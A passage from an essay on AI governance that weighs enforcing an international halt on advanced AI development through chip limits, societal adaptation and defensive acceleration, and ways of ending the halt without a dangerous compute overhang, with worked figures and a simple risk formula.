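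Deleting models would achieve less than it seems, because the best open-weight models trailed the closed ones by only about four months in early 2026. Inspectors also could not prove that no copy survived. Chips are easier to count and harder to copy than models, so limiting chips is the more dependable half of the plan.

The Iran deal also shows that politics can undo an agreement. The United States withdrew in 2018, and by July 2024 its secretary of state put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks. According to the essay, the deal collapsed because of politics and its design was sound. That is largely right, but an AI agreement would face politics too, and its breakout time could disappear faster because a violator would already own the chips.

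### Preparing society for what spreads

Governments could also accept that some AI abilities will spread and try to make them less harmful. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) consider it impractical and undesirable to keep extending restrictions to smaller developers, and perhaps one day to individual citizens, as training gets cheaper.

They also recommend what they call adaptation, which reduces the harm from a given AI ability after it has spread. They compare it to climate policy, in which governments cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. Society can intervene before somebody uses an AI system harmfully, before that use causes a first harm, and before that harm has wider effects.

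In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails and steal an arms manufacturer's secrets. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, which may prevent the attempt. It can train staff to recognise such emails and limit who sees sensitive files, so that the attempt fails. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that a successful theft is worth less. Similar measures against attacks on power or water systems include better intruder detection, AI-assisted defence, spare capacity and rapid repair plans.

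A halt would make defenders' work easier because the abilities they had to prepare for would change more slowly. If research stayed legal, defenders would have roughly 10 to 20 years before home computers could train a dangerous model. Governments could relax the controls on an ability once defences against it were good enough.

They would need some way to judge when that was. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) suggests choosing the shock to prepare for, identifying the capacities that should help a society cope with it, and finding ways for officials to measure each one, at least roughly. The result would still be a judgement, because only the shock itself would really test those capacities.

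In *d/acc*, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", Buterin wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. He also suggests making the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks legally liable for the damage, so that they have a reason to secure it in advance.

His main illustration is an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Air filters are everywhere, cheap testers detect the virus in a room, and about 60% of people wear a mask or stay home when a test tells them to. Suppose each case would otherwise infect three people and the filters reduce this to 1.8. If the 60% who cooperate then infect nobody, each case infects about 0.7 people on average and the outbreak shrinks. None of this requires knowing beforehand which virus is coming or who made it.

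Scher and colleagues reply that defence will not always win. They say some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be cheap to use and nearly impossible to stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is pessimistic about defensive acceleration for the same reason. Even where defenders eventually have the advantage, attackers may have it first. For example, it may be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but AI could learn to attack them before that work is finished. Scher and colleagues also expect a superintelligence to invent new kinds of weapon or manipulation.

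Filters and testers partly answer the point about biology, since they work against many airborne diseases. They would help less against a disease that spread by other routes, or against several released together. The point about superintelligence is much harder to answer, because nobody can rehearse a defence against methods that nobody has thought of. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, and it suits that role. Adaptation could let governments stop trying to find every small cluster that might train a model useful to criminals, but it does not justify removing the limit on the most powerful systems.

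### Ending the halt before it fails

Once nobody can enforce a halt, it will end whether or not governments have planned for it. A sudden end is dangerous because of overhang, which builds up while the halt is in place. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines overhang as the extent to which leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable if the rules allowed it.

Part of the overhang would exist from the first day, because the draft would keep large data centres running. At half capacity, one with 100,000 H100s can perform 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, in about eight months, or four with 8-bit arithmetic. Better algorithms and chips would then add to the overhang. The next table shows how much more effective training a fixed sum would buy at the end of the halt than at the start, assuming that speed per dollar rises 20% a year if research stays legal and 10%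 under a research ban.

| Length of halt | Research stays legal (1.7-fold a year) | Research ban (1.2-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 years | 1,200 times | 16 times |
| 20 years | 1.6 million times | 260 times |

A late collapse would therefore be worse than an early exit, because the jump in AI capabilities would be larger and more people could make it. Enforcement would probably fail when small clusters or home computers had become powerful enough for dangerous training. At an early exit, such training would still need large data centres, which inspectors could watch. AI Impacts also says that time is most valuable just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have the most relevant systems to study. Two years of progress is safer spread over two years than made all at once after a two-year pause.

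The case against this view is that developers could not use all of the overhang immediately. AI Impacts notes that a training run of 10^28 FLOP goes better if the company did one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. Companies would also lose revenue, investors and skilled staff during a halt, all of which normally speed up progress. Many algorithms work best, or can only be discovered, at large scale, so a cap would delay some discoveries as well as their use. Overhang also does no harm while the halt holds, or if governments lift it gradually.

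These points are good reasons to treat the table as an upper estimate. AI Impacts made them when GPT-4 was a leading model, and they are weaker now. AI systems do a growing share of AI research, and existing models could help developers catch up after a halt even if many staff had left. A well-enforced research ban would reduce the overhang far more than any of the obstacles AI Impacts lists.

AI Impacts recommends deciding in advance what replaces a cap, ideally a ceiling that rises gradually or safety checks on each run. Raising MIRI's ceiling from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP would take about four years if it rose fivefold a year and six years if it rose threefold. If a dangerous model needs 10^26 FLOP at the start and research stays legal, the limit of 16 unmonitored H100s holds for about 11 years. Governments would have to start raising the ceiling in year five to seven to finish by then. At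 threefold progress the limit holds for only five and a half years, so they would have to start almost immediately.

Raising the ceiling slowly would not make the exit safe by itself. With 1.7-fold progress, a dangerous model would need only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by year six, so a rising ceiling would probably reach that level in the first year of the exit. Developers would have to pass safety tests before each increase, and governments would have to be willing to stop if the tests went badly. An early exit therefore means approaching the dangerous level under supervision while only a few developers can reach it.

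That is also the main objection to it. If safety research has not succeeded, ending the halt causes the danger it was meant to prevent. Announcing a date could also weaken the halt, because companies would keep chips and staff ready for it and governments would have less reason to punish violations near the end. Ending the halt on a condition instead, such as a record of successful safety tests, would give them less to wait for. But AI Impacts warns that a cap can disappear suddenly when its condition is met, when a court strikes it down or when a rival's progress frightens the government into repealing it.

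Scher and colleagues concede that leaders may have to weigh the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves against the risk that a covert project builds it despite the agreement.

The choice depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that a covert project succeeds while the halt continues, and let *c* be the risk of catastrophe if it does. Let *e* be the risk if governments end the halt now, and *w* the risk if the halt holds and they end it later, after more safety research. Continuing is safer when

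*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *w* < *e*

Suppose that *c* is 60%, *e* is 30% and *w* is 10%. Leaders should continue the halt as long as they think a covert project has less than a 40% chance of success. If safety research has stalled and waiting would reduce the risk only to 25%, they should end the halt once that chance exceeds about 14%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a government can tolerate a leaky halt for much longer if safety research is making progress.

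The estimate of *p* would be the hardest to agree on because it would depend on intelligence that neither the United States nor China would want to share in full. Each would be judging the other's secret projects as well as those of smaller countries.
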